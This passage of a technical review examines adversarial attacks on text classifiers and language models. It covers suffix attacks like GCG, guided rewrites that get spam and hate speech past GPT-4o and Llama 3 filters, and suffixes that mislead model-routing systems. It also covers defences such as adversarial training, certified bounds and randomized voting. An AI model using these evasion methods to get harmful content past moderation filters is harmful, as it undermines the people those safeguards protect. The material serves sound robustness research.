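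But the models learned a narrow defence. Training against GCG protected them against BEAST, a weaker attack that also adds text at the end. When the attack inserted its tokens 90% of the way through the text, large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When it put the tokens at the beginning, no model was reliably protected, although Howe and colleagues ran that compute-intensive test only once per model. A model that had learned to ignore irrelevant text would do so wherever the text appeared, so these models seem to have learned something closer to discounting strange endings, which is itself a kind of shortcut.

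Howe and colleagues calculated how much computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate, and how this grows as the defender does more adversarial training. On logarithmic scales, the slope was below 1 for every model size. With a slope of 0.5, for example, if the defender doubled the training computation, the attacker would need only 41% more. The attacker therefore does increasingly well if both sides keep doubling their computation. For larger models, though, the whole curve shifted in the defender's favour. If that trend continued, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more computation than defending it, but this is an extrapolation.

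These slopes compare growth rates, not total computation. Before adversarial training, an attack on Spam that used a millionth of a Pythia model's pretraining computation, about the amount needed to train on 300,000 tokens, succeeded half the time. Adversarial training that used ten times as much computation cut the success rate to under 10%. The defender does this training once, whereas the attacker has to run the attack again for every new text and needs access to the model's gradients.

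### GPT-4o and Llama 3 as classifiers

The November 2025 paper *From Insight to Exploit* prompted GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, without task-specific fine-tuning, to recognise spam, hateful or offensive tweets, toxic comments and false political statements. It used 300 texts from one of the two spam datasets and 100 from each of the other datasets.

The baseline attack, PromptAttack, uses a language model to make fixed kinds of edits, such as typos, random characters, synonyms and unguided paraphrases. The paper's main attack rewrites the whole text, guided by up to eight rounds of feedback. The table shows both attacks' success rates.

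| Texts | GPT-4o, fixed edits | GPT-4o, guided rewrites | Llama 3, fixed edits | Llama 3, guided rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 1.0% | 51.5% | 0.0% | 63.5% |
| Other spam | 0.0% | 47.4% | 0.0% | 61.3% |
| Hateful or offensive tweets | 0.0% | 96.8% | 1.1% | 98.9% |
| Toxic comments | 0.0% | 75.0% | 0.0% | 86.0% |
| False political statements | 1.2% | 65.5% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

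The fixed edits almost never worked here, although roughly the same kinds of edit fooled BERT on most film reviews. This is the most interesting result for the artefact debate, because we would expect it if fine-tuning on a flawed dataset caused much of BERT's weakness.

Two features of the experiment make this less convincing. PromptAttack searches less thoroughly than TextFooler, and random swaps barely hurt BERT either. The texts were also all blatant cases, such as comments rated severely toxic, and every attack had to make something bad pass as acceptable. With no harmless texts in the sample, a model that flagged nearly everything would have seemed both accurate and robust. A fairer comparison would run TextFooler's search against a prompted model on ordinary film reviews.

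The guided rewrites succeeded far more often, but they are weak evidence of brittleness because some of them removed the insult or changed the claim. The spam results have a similar problem. The paper reports that the rewriting model often replaced links, phone numbers and email addresses with placeholders. A real spammer would have to restore the original details, which would give the filter another chance to catch the message.

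The paper also tested the successful rewrites on other classifiers, including smaller models fine-tuned for toxicity or hate speech. Between 68% and 100% of them fooled these too, a much higher transfer rate than Yuan and colleagues found for word swaps. The paper interprets this as a sign of a weakness that many models share. As with word swaps, though, the transfer could also be explained by rewriting that changed the texts' correct labels. All the rewritten tweets fooled the second classifier, and of the published examples, the tweet looks most like a text that has stopped being offensive.

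### A decision model from 2026

*JevAdvBench* (September 2026) comes closer to the fairer comparison, because it combines a recent model with a real search. Its target, Jev, takes a text, a question and a set of possible answers, and returns probabilities instead of prose. Like a prompted classifier, it can therefore answer a new question without task-specific fine-tuning. The benchmark has 862 questions from areas such as customer support and content moderation. Its attacks use Jev's answers to guide the next attempt, with up to 256 queries for synonym swaps and 64 for paraphrases.

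On a sample of 465 question-and-attack pairs, a single proposed edit changed 13.1% of Jev's correct decisions, while the full search changed 43.2%. PromptAttack's near-zero results might therefore have been quite a bit higher with feedback.

Even with the search, synonym swaps, paraphrases and reordered options each changed at most 9.1% of correct decisions. Asking the same question twice changed 0.17%, so the edits had a real effect. The effect was small compared with TextFooler's on BERT, but similar to the 5% to 14% that Morris and colleagues got against BERT after tightening TextFooler's filters. Part of the apparent progress since BERT may therefore come from stricter rules about which edits count.

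*JevAdvBench* used language models to check whether each edit preserved the correct answer, and they rejected 31% of the synonym swaps and 7% of the paraphrases. Edits that had fooled at least one model went through a second, stricter check, which could have removed some valid successes and lowered the success rates. A third check by another company's model was meant to limit this. As a shortcut, the paper used Jev's own stable answers for 586 of the 862 reference answers, but three other language models agreed with nearly all of those 586.

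Jev was much worse at resisting bad arguments. Adding a plausible but invalid argument for a wrong answer changed 77.2% of its correct decisions. *JevAdvBench* also gave the altered texts from all twelve of its attacks to eight open models of the same type. These texts changed 34.0% to 51.7% of those models' correct decisions, compared with 46.3% of Jev's. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* mentions that inserted text can similarly fool language models that judge whether a passage is relevant to a search.

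This is hard to blame on annotators. An artefact theorist could point to pretraining, because in ordinary writing an argument for a conclusion is usually some evidence that it is true. But that would mean the model is overusing a normally good clue, as a sentiment classifier might overuse "amazing". People are also persuaded by bad arguments, and it would help to know how many would have changed their answers after reading these.

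Stronger models also don't protect a system that rarely uses them. To save money, some services send each query to a cheap model first and pass it on to a better one only if the cheap model's answer seems doubtful. In *When Efficiency Backfires*, Sun, Chen and Li (2026) designed suffixes that mislead both the cheap model and the component that decides whether to pass the query on, so the query may never reach a model that would have answered correctly. In tests on 33 such systems, the largest drop in accuracy was 84.6%.

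### Shortcuts from the prompt

Prompted models can learn shortcuts without any change to their parameters. Suppose a prompt contains four labelled reviews, and the two positive ones happen to use the word "film" while the two negative ones use "movie". The model has to infer what the labels mean from these examples, and the choice of noun predicts the labels as well as the sentiment does.

Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* by planting such patterns in the examples. The models tended to use them, and larger models were more likely to do so, presumably because a model that is better at finding patterns in a prompt is also better at finding accidental ones. The experiment is from 2023, so current models may behave differently. But it does mean that a prompt with examples is a poor way to rule out artefacts, because the examples are a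 tiny training set, and accidental patterns are most common in small sets.

Some evidence also suggests that models already rely on shortcuts before they are given a task. *Simulating Human-Like Learning Dynamics with LLM-Empowered Agents* (2025) describes earlier work in which large language models relied on word overlap, negation, position and style. NLI classifiers also learned to use word overlap and negation from crowdworkers' sentences. The large language models' pretraining data may have included those datasets, or the clues may work often enough in ordinary language that models learn them from any large body of text. Only the first case would be a dataset artefact in the strict sense.

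### Planted shortcuts in larger models

To test whether larger models resist shortcuts in fine-tuning, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, added artificial shortcuts to three datasets. They inserted "honestly" into none of the one-star Yelp reviews, a quarter of the two-star ones, and so on up to all of the five-star ones. If the five ratings are equally common, a review containing the word has a 40% chance of being five-star and no chance of being one-star. They then fine-tuned four models and tested them on reviews with the same pattern and on reviews with the pattern reversed.

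Other clues were subtler. One was whether the reviewer claimed to be writing from a country or a city, with different place names in training and testing. Another was whether the text imitated Shakespeare or Hemingway. In the beer reviews, the opinion of the aroma matched the rating for mouthfeel. The table shows how many points of F1, averaged over the labels, each model lost when the pattern was reversed.

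| Planted clue | BERT | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Honestly" (Yelp) | 31.0 | 4.2 | 56.2 | 9.9 |
| Country or city (Yelp) | 33.4 | 4.3 | 6.9 | 1.9 |
| Formal or casual style (Yelp) | 21.5 | 3.0 | 10.0 | 25.1 |
| "Honestly" (emotions) | 48.1 | 32.0 | 11.0 | 22.9 |
| Shakespeare or Hemingway (emotions) | 45.1 | 31.3 | 34.0 | 36.7 |
| Opinion of the aroma (beer) | 21.1 | 2.5 | 8.9 | 22.6 |

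The larger models usually lost less performance than BERT, but each was still misled by at least one clue. Place names barely affected Llama 3 8B, but it did slightly worse than BERT on the beer test. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a more capable model may be better at detecting subtle patterns, including ones it shouldn't use.

Some of the differences are weaker evidence than they appear. The largest loss in the table, 56.2 points, was not statistically significant, so the runs must have varied widely. Llama 2 7B lost only 4.2 points on the same task, but it scored just 51.4 even when "honestly" was a reliable clue, compared with BERT's 62.5. It may have resisted the shortcut partly because it learned less from the training data overall.

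Clues like these can be linked to the label more or less strongly, and when Zhou and colleagues weakened the link, the losses mostly shrank. A larger model can therefore still be brittle because of its fine-tuning data, so the results for Howe and colleagues' larger classifiers on IMDB or Spam don't count against the artefact explanation in the way that PasswordMatch does.

### Does fine-tuning make models easier to fool?

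If fine-tuning introduces shortcuts, more fine-tuning might make a model more brittle. Qin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains*, tested this with models from Hugging Face, a site where people share models and often fine-tune one another's. They selected ten pairs from 45,688 text classifiers, each pair consisting of a model and a fine-tuned version of it. They attacked both models in each pair with six methods, including TextFooler, PWWS, HotFlip and TextBugger, using 100 reviews from each of four sentiment datasets.

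The average success rate over all the models was 52.70%, and Qin and colleagues report that fine-tuning raised it by 12.60% on average. In all eight pairs of BERT-type models, the second model was easier to fool. In both pairs based on ELECTRA, the model that RTD-Guard uses, it was harder to fool. (The paper attributes the 12.60% to BERT-type models in one place, but elsewhere gives 16.84 percentage points for the eight BERT pairs. The lower figure would fit an average over all ten pairs if the success rate fell by about four points in each ELECTRA pair.)

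Qin and colleagues suggest that pretraining ELECTRA to spot replaced tokens resembles training it against word swaps. This is plausible, but two pairs of models are very little evidence. Both models in a pair also had the same pretraining, so it isn't obvious why the benefit of that pretraining would grow with more fine-tuning.

The rise for BERT-type models has a bigger problem, which is that Qin and colleagues attacked every model with English reviews, whatever its task or language. One of the two largest rises, of more than 30 points, was for an English hate-speech detector adapted to detect harassment in Spanish tweets. The other, of more than 35 points, was for a financial sentiment classifier adapted to classify text by environmental, social and governance topics. There is no reason to expect either adapted model to be good at judging English film reviews. The study counts any wrong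 answer to an altered text as a successful attack, so a model that had merely stopped doing sentiment analysis would seem to have become more fragile.

Texts that fooled the first model in a pair also fooled the second 78.57% of the time, compared with an average of 58.24% for the standard attack texts. This suggests some weaknesses survive fine-tuning, though mismatched tasks could also inflate this figure. The first model in each pair was already a fine-tuned classifier, so the study compares more fine-tuning with less. A better test would use the same edits to attack one pretrained model on a single task, first when it is only prompted and then after it is fine-tuned on that task's dataset, and would have people check the labels.

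## What training on perturbed text changes

If fine-tuning on ordinary texts leaves a classifier open to attack, fine-tuning it on altered texts should make it harder to fool. Researchers have tried several versions of this, which differ mainly in how they choose the alterations. In each version, the altered text keeps the label of the original. Training on counterfactual edits, which change the label, is a separate remedy. The results matter to anyone who runs a filter, and they may also help explain why attacks work.

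### Adding stored adversarial examples

The simplest method is to attack the training set once, add every altered text that fools the model with its original label, and train a new model on the enlarged set. Jin and colleagues did this using TextFooler to attack BERT. Accuracy under attack rose from 11.5% to 18.7% on MR and from 4.0% to 8.3% on SNLI. TextFooler also had to change 21.0% of the words on MR, up from 16.7%.

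Morris and colleagues couldn't reproduce the gain on MR. TextFooler produced 7,382 adversarial examples from 9,595 training sentences, and their stricter TFAdjusted produced 825. They trained five models on each enlarged set and five on the original, with different random seeds, then attacked all of them again. Adding either set of examples made no significant difference to robustness.

The models' robustness varied a lot from seed to seed, and even from one epoch (a pass through the training data) to the next. Morris and colleagues suggest that Jin's team may have trained one model per training set and happened to get a more robust one the second time. The choice of test sentences can't explain the 7.2-point gain on MR, because with 1,000 sentences the standard error of the difference is only about 1.6 points. Variation between training runs could explain it, so the gain is weak evidence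 that training on perturbed text improves robustness until someone repeats it over several runs.

Stored adversarial examples may also help little because they target the old model's weak points. The new model has its own, and the attack searches for them afresh. In transfer tests by Yuan and colleagues, more than half of the examples made against one model failed to fool another of the same type.

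Training on stored misspellings seems to work better. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) trained DeBERTa, a newer relative of BERT, on MR plus examples from DeepWordBug, an attack that misspells words. Accuracy under DeepWordBug rose from 20.1% to 37.4%.

### Substituting words at random

Attacking a whole training set is slow, so Hauser and colleagues tried a cheaper method that only imitates an attack. For every batch of training texts, it works as follows:

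1. Use the gradient to find the 40% of words in each text that matter most to the prediction, leaving out stop words.
2. For each of these, list all the words with a similarity above 0.5, using the same word vectors as TextFooler.
3. Pick one at random, with a probability proportional to 1 minus its similarity.
4. Train on the original batch and the altered one together, with the same labels.

For example, if a word has three candidates with similarities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, their weights are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, so the method picks them 11%, 33% and 56% of the time. It favours the least similar words because attacks also favour them.

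The method never checks whether an altered text fools the model, so it is data augmentation rather than adversarial training, though it gives the model different altered copies in every epoch. Many of these copies must be bad English, and Hauser and colleagues admit it is debatable whether a text with 40% of its words swapped is still a valid input. They argue that the attacks are allowed to swap the same share of words.

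### Searching for perturbations during training

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training texts. Adversarial training in the strict sense minimises the average of the worst loss that an attacker could cause:

min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_{x′ ∈ A(x)} L(x′, y; θ) ].

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, A(x) is the set of allowed alterations of the text x, and L is the loss on the correct label y. The inner maximum is the attack, in which the program searches for alterations that raise the current model's loss as much as possible. The outer minimum is training, in which the program adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on those alterations. Each new search uses the adjusted model, so the altered texts change as the model changes, unlike a stored set of examples.

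Searching over real words takes many queries per text, so many methods search over embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens. Projected gradient descent (PGD) adds a small random shift to the vectors, moves the shift in the direction that raises the loss, and shortens it if it exceeds a limit ε. This requires only one or a few backward passes.

The shifted vectors generally don't belong to any word. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) describes attacks on a text's numerical features as "only very crude proxies" for real rewording, and also generates attacks by having a language model paraphrase the text. Another compromise is to require each shifted vector to be a weighted average of the vectors of a word's synonyms.

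*Improving the Adversarial Robustness of NLP Models by Information Bottleneck* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) compared PGD with two other embedding methods, FreeLB and TA-VAT. The table shows BERT's accuracy under TextFooler, which could change at most 15% of the words. SST-2 is a version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank.

| Training | SST-2 | AG News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.3% | 9.1% | 0.8% |
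| PGD | 27.9% | 59.0% | 35.7% |
| FreeLB | 29.5% | 13.6% | 38.3% |
| TA-VAT | 34.6% | 56.7% | 38.3% |

None of these methods reduced clean accuracy, and on IMDB it rose by about a point. But the gains in accuracy under attack varied widely. FreeLB did almost nothing on AG News, where PGD added 50 points, although both methods shift the same kind of vectors. All three methods gained little on SST-2. On MR, which draws on the same film reviews, Raina and colleagues similarly found that PGD raised DeBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler only from 17.8% to 19.9%. Part of the reason may be that a bad word swap in a short review is more likely to change the correct label, which training cannot fix.

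Dong, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?*, used weighted averages of synonyms' vectors. Their loss has two parts:

−log q(y | x) + β · KL( q(· | x) ‖ q(· | x′) ).

The first part rewards the right answer on the original text. In the second part, q(· | x) is the model's label probabilities, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far those probabilities move when x becomes x′. The weight β was 10 on IMDB. BERT's accuracy under the Genetic attack rose from 38.1% to 74.8%.

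Dong and colleagues found that the longer a model trains on perturbed text, the further its parameters drift from their pretrained values. They think this drift makes the model forget useful features of language. When they added a term to the training objective that rewards the model for keeping information from the pretrained model, accuracy under attack rose to 77.2%.

The robust model's clean accuracy was about 78%, while other studies get about 91% on IMDB from an ordinary BERT. Attacks lower the robust model's accuracy by only about a point, but it makes more than twice as many mistakes as the ordinary model on unaltered texts. If an attacker alters a fraction a of the texts, the ordinary model's accuracy is 91(1 − a) + 38.1a and the robust model's is 78.3(1 − a) + 77.2a. These are equal when a is about 0.25, so on these figures the training improves overall accuracy only if an attacker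 alters more than about a quarter of the texts. A spam filter might face that many altered texts, but a tool that sorts film reviews wouldn't.

### Comparing the methods on two datasets

Hauser and colleagues used BERT to compare three of the methods with ordinary training. For the search during training, they used a fast attack from another paper that two of them co-wrote.

| Dataset and training | TextFooler's success | Clean accuracy | Training time | Epochs |
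|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, ordinary | 84.99% | 94.57% | 19 min | 2 |
| AG News, random substitution | 52.37% | 94.82% | 5 h 33 min | 12 |
| AG News, stored examples | 56.20% | 94.26% | 45 h 14 min | 2 |
| AG News, search during training | 34.54% | 92.83% | 160 h 15 min | 12 |
| Yelp, ordinary | 90.47% | 97.31% | 32 min | 2 |
| Yelp, random substitution | 29.79% | 97.10% | 9 h 8 min | 12 |
| Yelp, stored examples | 95.12% | 96.65% | 56 h 53 min | 2 |
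| Yelp, search during training | 59.52% | 95.94% | 107 h 56 min | 5 |

On AG News, searching for adversarial examples during training gave the best protection, but it took almost 30 times as long as random substitution and lowered clean accuracy by 1.7 points. On Yelp, random substitution did best, but that comparison isn't quite fair because Hauser and colleagues ran out of computing time and stopped the search-based training before it had converged.

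The results for stored examples disagree with each other and with earlier work. On AG News, training on stored examples cut TextFooler's success by 29 points. The AG News set was about 14 times the size of the one Morris's team had for MR, but more examples don't always help, since Yelp's set was even larger and gave no protection. Hauser and colleagues suspect that Yelp's examples were weaker training material because the reviews are so easy to attack. TextFooler changed only 16% of the words in them, compared with 24% on AG News. Chance may also have played a part, since Hauser's team gives a single result for each training method and Morris's team found large differences between seeds.

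The ordinary models trained for two epochs and the random-substitution models for twelve. No ordinary model trained for twelve, so some of the difference could come from the longer training, though that alone seems unlikely to explain a 60-point drop on Yelp.

Training with random substitution lowered the success rate of TextFooler with a corrected similarity check from 25% to 16% on AG News and from 49% to 14% on Yelp. On AG News, correcting the similarity check lowered the success rate more than retraining the model did.

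### Bounding every allowed substitution

A failed attack shows only that one search found no adversarial example. Certified training tries to prove that none can be made from a fixed list of substitutes for each word, by calculating limits on the model's output that hold for every combination of substitutes. Long texts have too many combinations to try one by one. Dong and colleagues count about 6¹⁰⁸, or 10⁸⁴, for an average IMDB review.

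Interval bound propagation avoids this by replacing each word's list with a box. For example, suppose a review consists of one word, "delightful", which has two permitted synonyms, and each of the three words has a vector of two numbers, a and b. The classifier computes the score s = 2a − b − 0.9 and labels the review positive if s is above zero.

| Word | a | b | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| delightful | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
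| pleasing | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| charming | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Across the three words, a lies between 0.6 and 1.0 and b between 0.1 and 0.4. The lowest score in that box comes from the smallest a and the largest b, which give 2 × 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.1. No word has that pair of values, and all three words score above zero, but the method still can't certify the review. In a deeper network, the program passes the lower and upper limits through each layer in turn, and they tend to get looser along the way.

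Certified training puts the worst-case score into the loss. With the loss log(1 + e^(−s)), a worst-case score of −0.1 gives a loss of 0.74. If training changes the weight on b from −1 to −0.5, the worst-case score becomes 1.2 − 0.2 − 0.9 = +0.1, the loss falls to 0.64, and the review is certified as positive whichever of the three words it uses. But if b carried real information about sentiment, reducing its weight will lower clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues note that certified training does reduce clean accuracy.

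Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, use a different bound for LSTMs and convolutional networks. If δ is the change in the input vector, the change in output i satisfies

|F_i(x + δ) − F_i(x)| ≤ Σ_j M_ij |δ_j| + ½ Σ_jk T_ijk |δ_j| |δ_k|.

M_ij caps how steeply output i can change with input j, and T_ijk caps how quickly that slope can change. Training adds the sizes of M and T to the loss, so the model learns to respond more gently to changes in its input. Bouri and colleagues say the second term makes the guarantee tighter, but that doesn't follow from this formula. M limits the slope at every input, so the first sum is already a valid bound as long as all the points between x and x + δ count as inputs, and adding the second term can only loosen it. If penalising the curvature helps, it must be because training then finds a better model.

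The results are also hard to interpret. On Yahoo! Answers, a dataset of questions in ten topics, the method's convolutional network had 90.7% accuracy under the SememePSO attack, compared with 67.3% for an earlier version that penalised only the slope. But its accuracy on unperturbed texts was 63.3%, compared with 72.8% for the earlier version. Accuracy under attack can be the higher figure because it counts only texts that the model classified correctly before the attack. Over all texts, the network's accuracy under attack would be about 0.907 × 63.3%, or 57%.

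Bouri and colleagues define the measure the same way for every method. But for every competing method in their results, accuracy under attack is below clean accuracy, as would be expected if those figures were calculated over all texts. In that case, the new method would be about ten points worse than its predecessor on this test, not 23.4 points better. The paper also calls these figures certified accuracy, although they come from running attacks. A certified figure would be the share of texts for which the bound proves that no allowed substitution changes the label.

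A guarantee also covers only the word substitutions on the defender's list. Bouri's team point out that many certified methods assume the defender knows which synonyms the attacker will use, and that this is often unrealistic. In 2021, Hauser and colleagues wrote that interval methods didn't scale to large models and datasets. The models in *S-GBT* are still much smaller than BERT.

### Voting over random rewrites

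Hauser and colleagues added a second defence that works after training. When a text arrives, the program makes eight copies, replaces 40% of the words in each (apart from stop words) with random similar words, adds up the model's scores over the eight copies, and picks the label with the highest total. These are the results against TextFooler:

| Defence | AG News, clean accuracy | AG News, attack success | Yelp, clean accuracy | Yelp, attack success |
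|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.57% | 84.99% | 97.31% | 90.47% |
| Voting only | 87.89% | 10.32% | 94.50% | 6.07% |
| Random substitution only | 94.82% | 52.37% | 97.10% | 29.79% |
| Both | 93.84% | 3.93% | 96.59% | 4.37% |

Voting without the training lowers clean accuracy on AG News by almost seven points, because an ordinary BERT performs poorly on text with so many odd words. With both defences, versions of PWWS and BERT-ATTACK limited to similar words succeeded less than 5% of the time.

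Hauser and colleagues acknowledge a serious limitation of these figures. They attacked the model without the vote, collected the successful examples, and then checked how many the vote corrected, so the attacks could not adapt to it.

In the toy classifier that adds up word scores, for example, changing "delightful and funny but slow" to "pleasing and funny but slow" lowered the total from +1.0 to −0.2, and the attack stopped there because the label had flipped. Suppose the vote replaces each of the three main words 40% of the time. If the replacements for "pleasing" score +1.0 on average, and those for "funny" and "slow" score the same as the originals, the average total is −0.2 + 0.4 × (1.0 − 0.2) = +0.12, so the vote restores the right answer.

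An attacker who could query the whole system would see that the attack had failed and continue. Swapping "funny" for "amusing", which scores +0.4, lowers the total to −0.7. If the replacements for "amusing" average +0.9, the vote is now −0.7 + 0.32 + 0.4 × (0.9 − 0.4) = −0.18, and the label flips.

Testing a defence this way, with attacks designed for the complete system and its workings, is called adaptive evaluation. Hauser and colleagues expect their system would remain hard to attack, because its random answers make it difficult to tell which words to replace. They may be right, since an attacker would have to repeat many queries to average out the noise. But the 4% success rate is for attackers who don't know about the vote.

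Voting can also provide a guarantee that holds against adaptive attackers. *CluCERT* (2025), which applies the idea to large language models, defines the vote as

g(w) = arg max_c P[ f(T(w)) = c ],

where T(w) is a random rewrite of the text w, f is the underlying model, and c runs over the labels. A simplified case shows where such a guarantee can come from. Suppose the program replaces each word 80% of the time with a random pick from a list of synonyms, and that the attacker's word has the same list as the word it replaced. Then the attacker's word survives in only 20% of the rewrites, and the others are just as they would have been without the attack. One swap can therefore shift a label's share of the vote by at most 20 points. A label with 75% keeps at least 55% and still wins.

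With two swaps, at least one survives in 1 − 0.8² = 36% of the rewrites, so the guarantee no longer holds. If the program replaced words only 40% of the time, as in Hauser's system, a single swap could in theory shift the vote by 60 percentage points. A strong guarantee therefore requires so much rewriting that the model may have difficulty classifying the text at all.

### Confidence scores that mislead the attack

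A model can also seem robust because its confidence scores are useless to an attacker. Raina and colleagues showed this by dividing all of a trained model's scores by a number T, called the temperature, before the softmax:

P(c | x; T) = exp(l_c / T) / Σ_i exp(l_i / T),

where l_c is the score for label c. Dividing by T doesn't change which label has the highest score, so the model gives exactly the same answers as before. A very small T just makes it almost completely confident in all of them.

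Suppose the scores are 2 and 0, which give a probability of 0.88, and deleting an important word lowers the first score to 1, which gives 0.73. TextFooler would use this drop to rank the word as important. Dividing by T = 0.01 makes the scores 200 and 0 before the deletion and 100 and 0 after it. Both probabilities are then so close to 1 that a computer will normally round them to exactly 1, so the attack has no information about which words matter. Gradient-based methods have the same problem because the gradient is almost zero.

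These are the results for DeBERTa on MR. DDi-AT is an adversarial training method that had shown promise on images.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Under TextFooler | Under PWWS | Under DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0% | 17.8% | 20.4% | 20.1% |
| Ordinary, confidence raised | 89.0% | 54.4% | 59.3% | 65.6% |
| PGD | 88.2% | 19.9% | 26.7% | 26.1% |
| PGD with normalised gradients | 88.6% | 58.0% | 64.5% | 67.0% |
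| DDi-AT | 87.9% | 56.5% | 61.1% | 66.7% |

Changing a model's confidence without changing any of its answers tripled its accuracy under TextFooler. DDi-AT appears similarly robust, but Raina and colleagues traced its extreme confidence to a training step that rescales the gradients to a standard size. Adding that step to PGD made PGD seem robust too, so researchers could produce misleading robustness results unintentionally. Most of the apparent robustness disappeared when the attacker chose a better temperature before searching for adversarial examples.

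Rescaling doesn't change the model's labels, so it should not affect an attack that uses only those labels, like the one by Guo and colleagues. Running such an attack alongside TextFooler would be a simple check on large gains, such as PGD's 50 points on AG News. A platform that hides its scores makes TextFooler's search harder, but the adversarial examples still exist, and a different search could find them.

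### Attacks that weren't in the training

Real attackers can use kinds of edits that the defender didn't train on. When Raina's team trained DeBERTa on stored misspellings, accuracy rose by 17 points under the same attack but by less than 5 under TextFooler. Howe and colleagues found similarly narrow gains with nonsense suffixes.

Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, tested spam filters using only edits that survive delivery as a real text message. They trained their own filters on some attacks and kept others back. The protection from this training carried over almost completely to new attacks of the kinds used in training, but it was substantially weaker against attacks on the text's encoding, such as replacing letters with lookalikes from other alphabets. This makes sense if a filter learns to handle particular kinds of damage, because a lookalike letter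 usually gives a model different tokens from an ordinary typo.

To address this, they combined an adversarially trained filter with others that split text into tokens differently. This builds on Yuan and colleagues' finding that adversarial examples transfer poorly between models with different input units. The best version could flag a message even when only a minority of the filters classified it as spam. It caught much more altered spam, but it also flagged more legitimate messages, which is a problem if one of them contains a bank's login code.

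*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* tested transfer more widely. The models it attacked score texts instead of classifying them, which makes failures easy to define. One is a reranker, which sorts search results by relevance. The first three attacks in the table succeed if an irrelevant passage moves to the top of the results. The last succeeds if adding an unrelated sentence to a relevant passage raises the passage's score.

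| Training | Typos and simple word edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Masked-model swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.2% | 97.9% | 93.8% | 21.1% |
| Typos and simple word edits | 75.6% | 95.2% | 90.7% | 23.0% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 85.2% | 88.3% | 91.4% | 21.8% |
| PGD on embeddings | 91.1% | 97.6% | 94.9% | 20.1% |
| Inserted text | 96.2% | 100% | 95.9% | 0.2% |
| All four combined | 80.8% | 94.5% | 92.4% | 0.3% |

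The success rates for swaps stay high because the attacks could take up to 512 steps and try 256 candidates at each, so the number of steps taken is more informative. Gradient-guided swaps took an average of 62 steps against the ordinary reranker, 178 against the one trained on such swaps, and 106 against the one trained on simple typos. Robustness therefore transferred between character edits and word swaps, but almost none transferred from either to inserted sentences. Training on inserted text nearly eliminated the weakness to inserted sentences but made the reranker slightly easier to fool with swaps.

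None of the training methods reduced the reranker's average performance on ordinary searches. The paper also found that smaller attack budgets can make models seem more robust than they are. Many of the attacks on BERT in this section stop after a few hundred queries, so their results may overstate robustness.

### Unfamiliar words or shortcuts?

Hauser and colleagues conclude from results with random substitution that adversarial examples are closely related to the fine-tuning data. They think attacks work by producing texts unlike any in that data, so a model trained on similar texts can resist them. The results fit this explanation and the shortcut explanation about equally well, because random substitution changes two things at once.

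One effect of training on perturbed text is that the model becomes more familiar with rare words. TextFooler's replacements typically occur only 18 or 19 times in the training data. Lists of similar words contain many words this rare, so substituting words at random from these lists shows them to the model far more often, in sentences where their meaning is fairly clear.

Training on perturbed text also changes the link between words and labels. In the MR data, "toilet" occurs only in negative sentences and "bathroom" only in positive ones. Suppose each occurs in five sentences, and the program swaps one for the other in half of the altered copies. In each epoch, "bathroom" then appears in five original positive sentences, about 2.5 positive copies and about 2.5 negative ones. It now appears with a positive label 75% of the time instead of always, so it gives a model weaker evidence that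 a sentence is positive.

Results for different attacks don't separate the two explanations either. When Hauser's team limited BERT-ATTACK to similar words, training with random substitution barely reduced the attack's success rate on AG News, from 20.7% to 18.6%. BERT-ATTACK usually substitutes fairly common words, so this fits the idea that the training works by making rare words familiar. But its replacements are also common on Yelp, where its success rate fell from 49.5% to 16.5%.

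A better experiment would make the two changes separately. One model could train on substitutions that use only words already common in the dataset, which would even out their links to the labels without introducing unfamiliar words. Another could train on many more rare words, but only in texts with the label that each word already occurs with most often. If only the second model became robust, unfamiliar words would be the better explanation, and the opposite result would favour shortcuts.

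The experiment would also need people to check the altered texts. Hauser's crowdworkers accepted only 24% of TextFooler's swaps. Random substitution uses the same word vectors and the same loose limit, so it must often train the model to keep the old label even when the meaning has changed. In all of these results, a model counts as robust if it still labels a film review positive after "riveting" becomes "baffling", though it may have learned to ignore a word that should affect the label.

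## What removing dataset artefacts changes

If models are brittle because they learned shortcuts from flawed data, training them on data with fewer artefacts should make them less brittle. Most attempts add edited texts with new labels to the training set, though some discard the examples most suspected of containing artefacts or give them less weight.

### One edited review, two uses

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of a counterfactual edit to an IMDB review. In the original, a critic complains that a film-maker's efforts "add up to so very little" and that the film "fails miserably to create any meaningful connection with the audience". In the edited version, the efforts "come to fruition" and the film "creates a deep connection". The "promising" premise becomes "perfect" and the "copious" gags become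 "hilarious". The edit keeps the remark that "offbeat humour abounds", but changes the correct label from negative to positive.

Pairs made up of an original text and an edited version with the opposite label can go into a training set, which is then called counterfactually augmented data. The words that both versions share don't help a model tell the labels apart, so it has to learn from the words that differ. Pairs can also go into a test set. A contrast set is a test example together with one or more small edits of it, most of which change the right answer. Gardner and colleagues recommend that experts write these edits without consulting a model, so that the edits don't target one model's quirks. They call adversarial examples almost the opposite of contrast sets.

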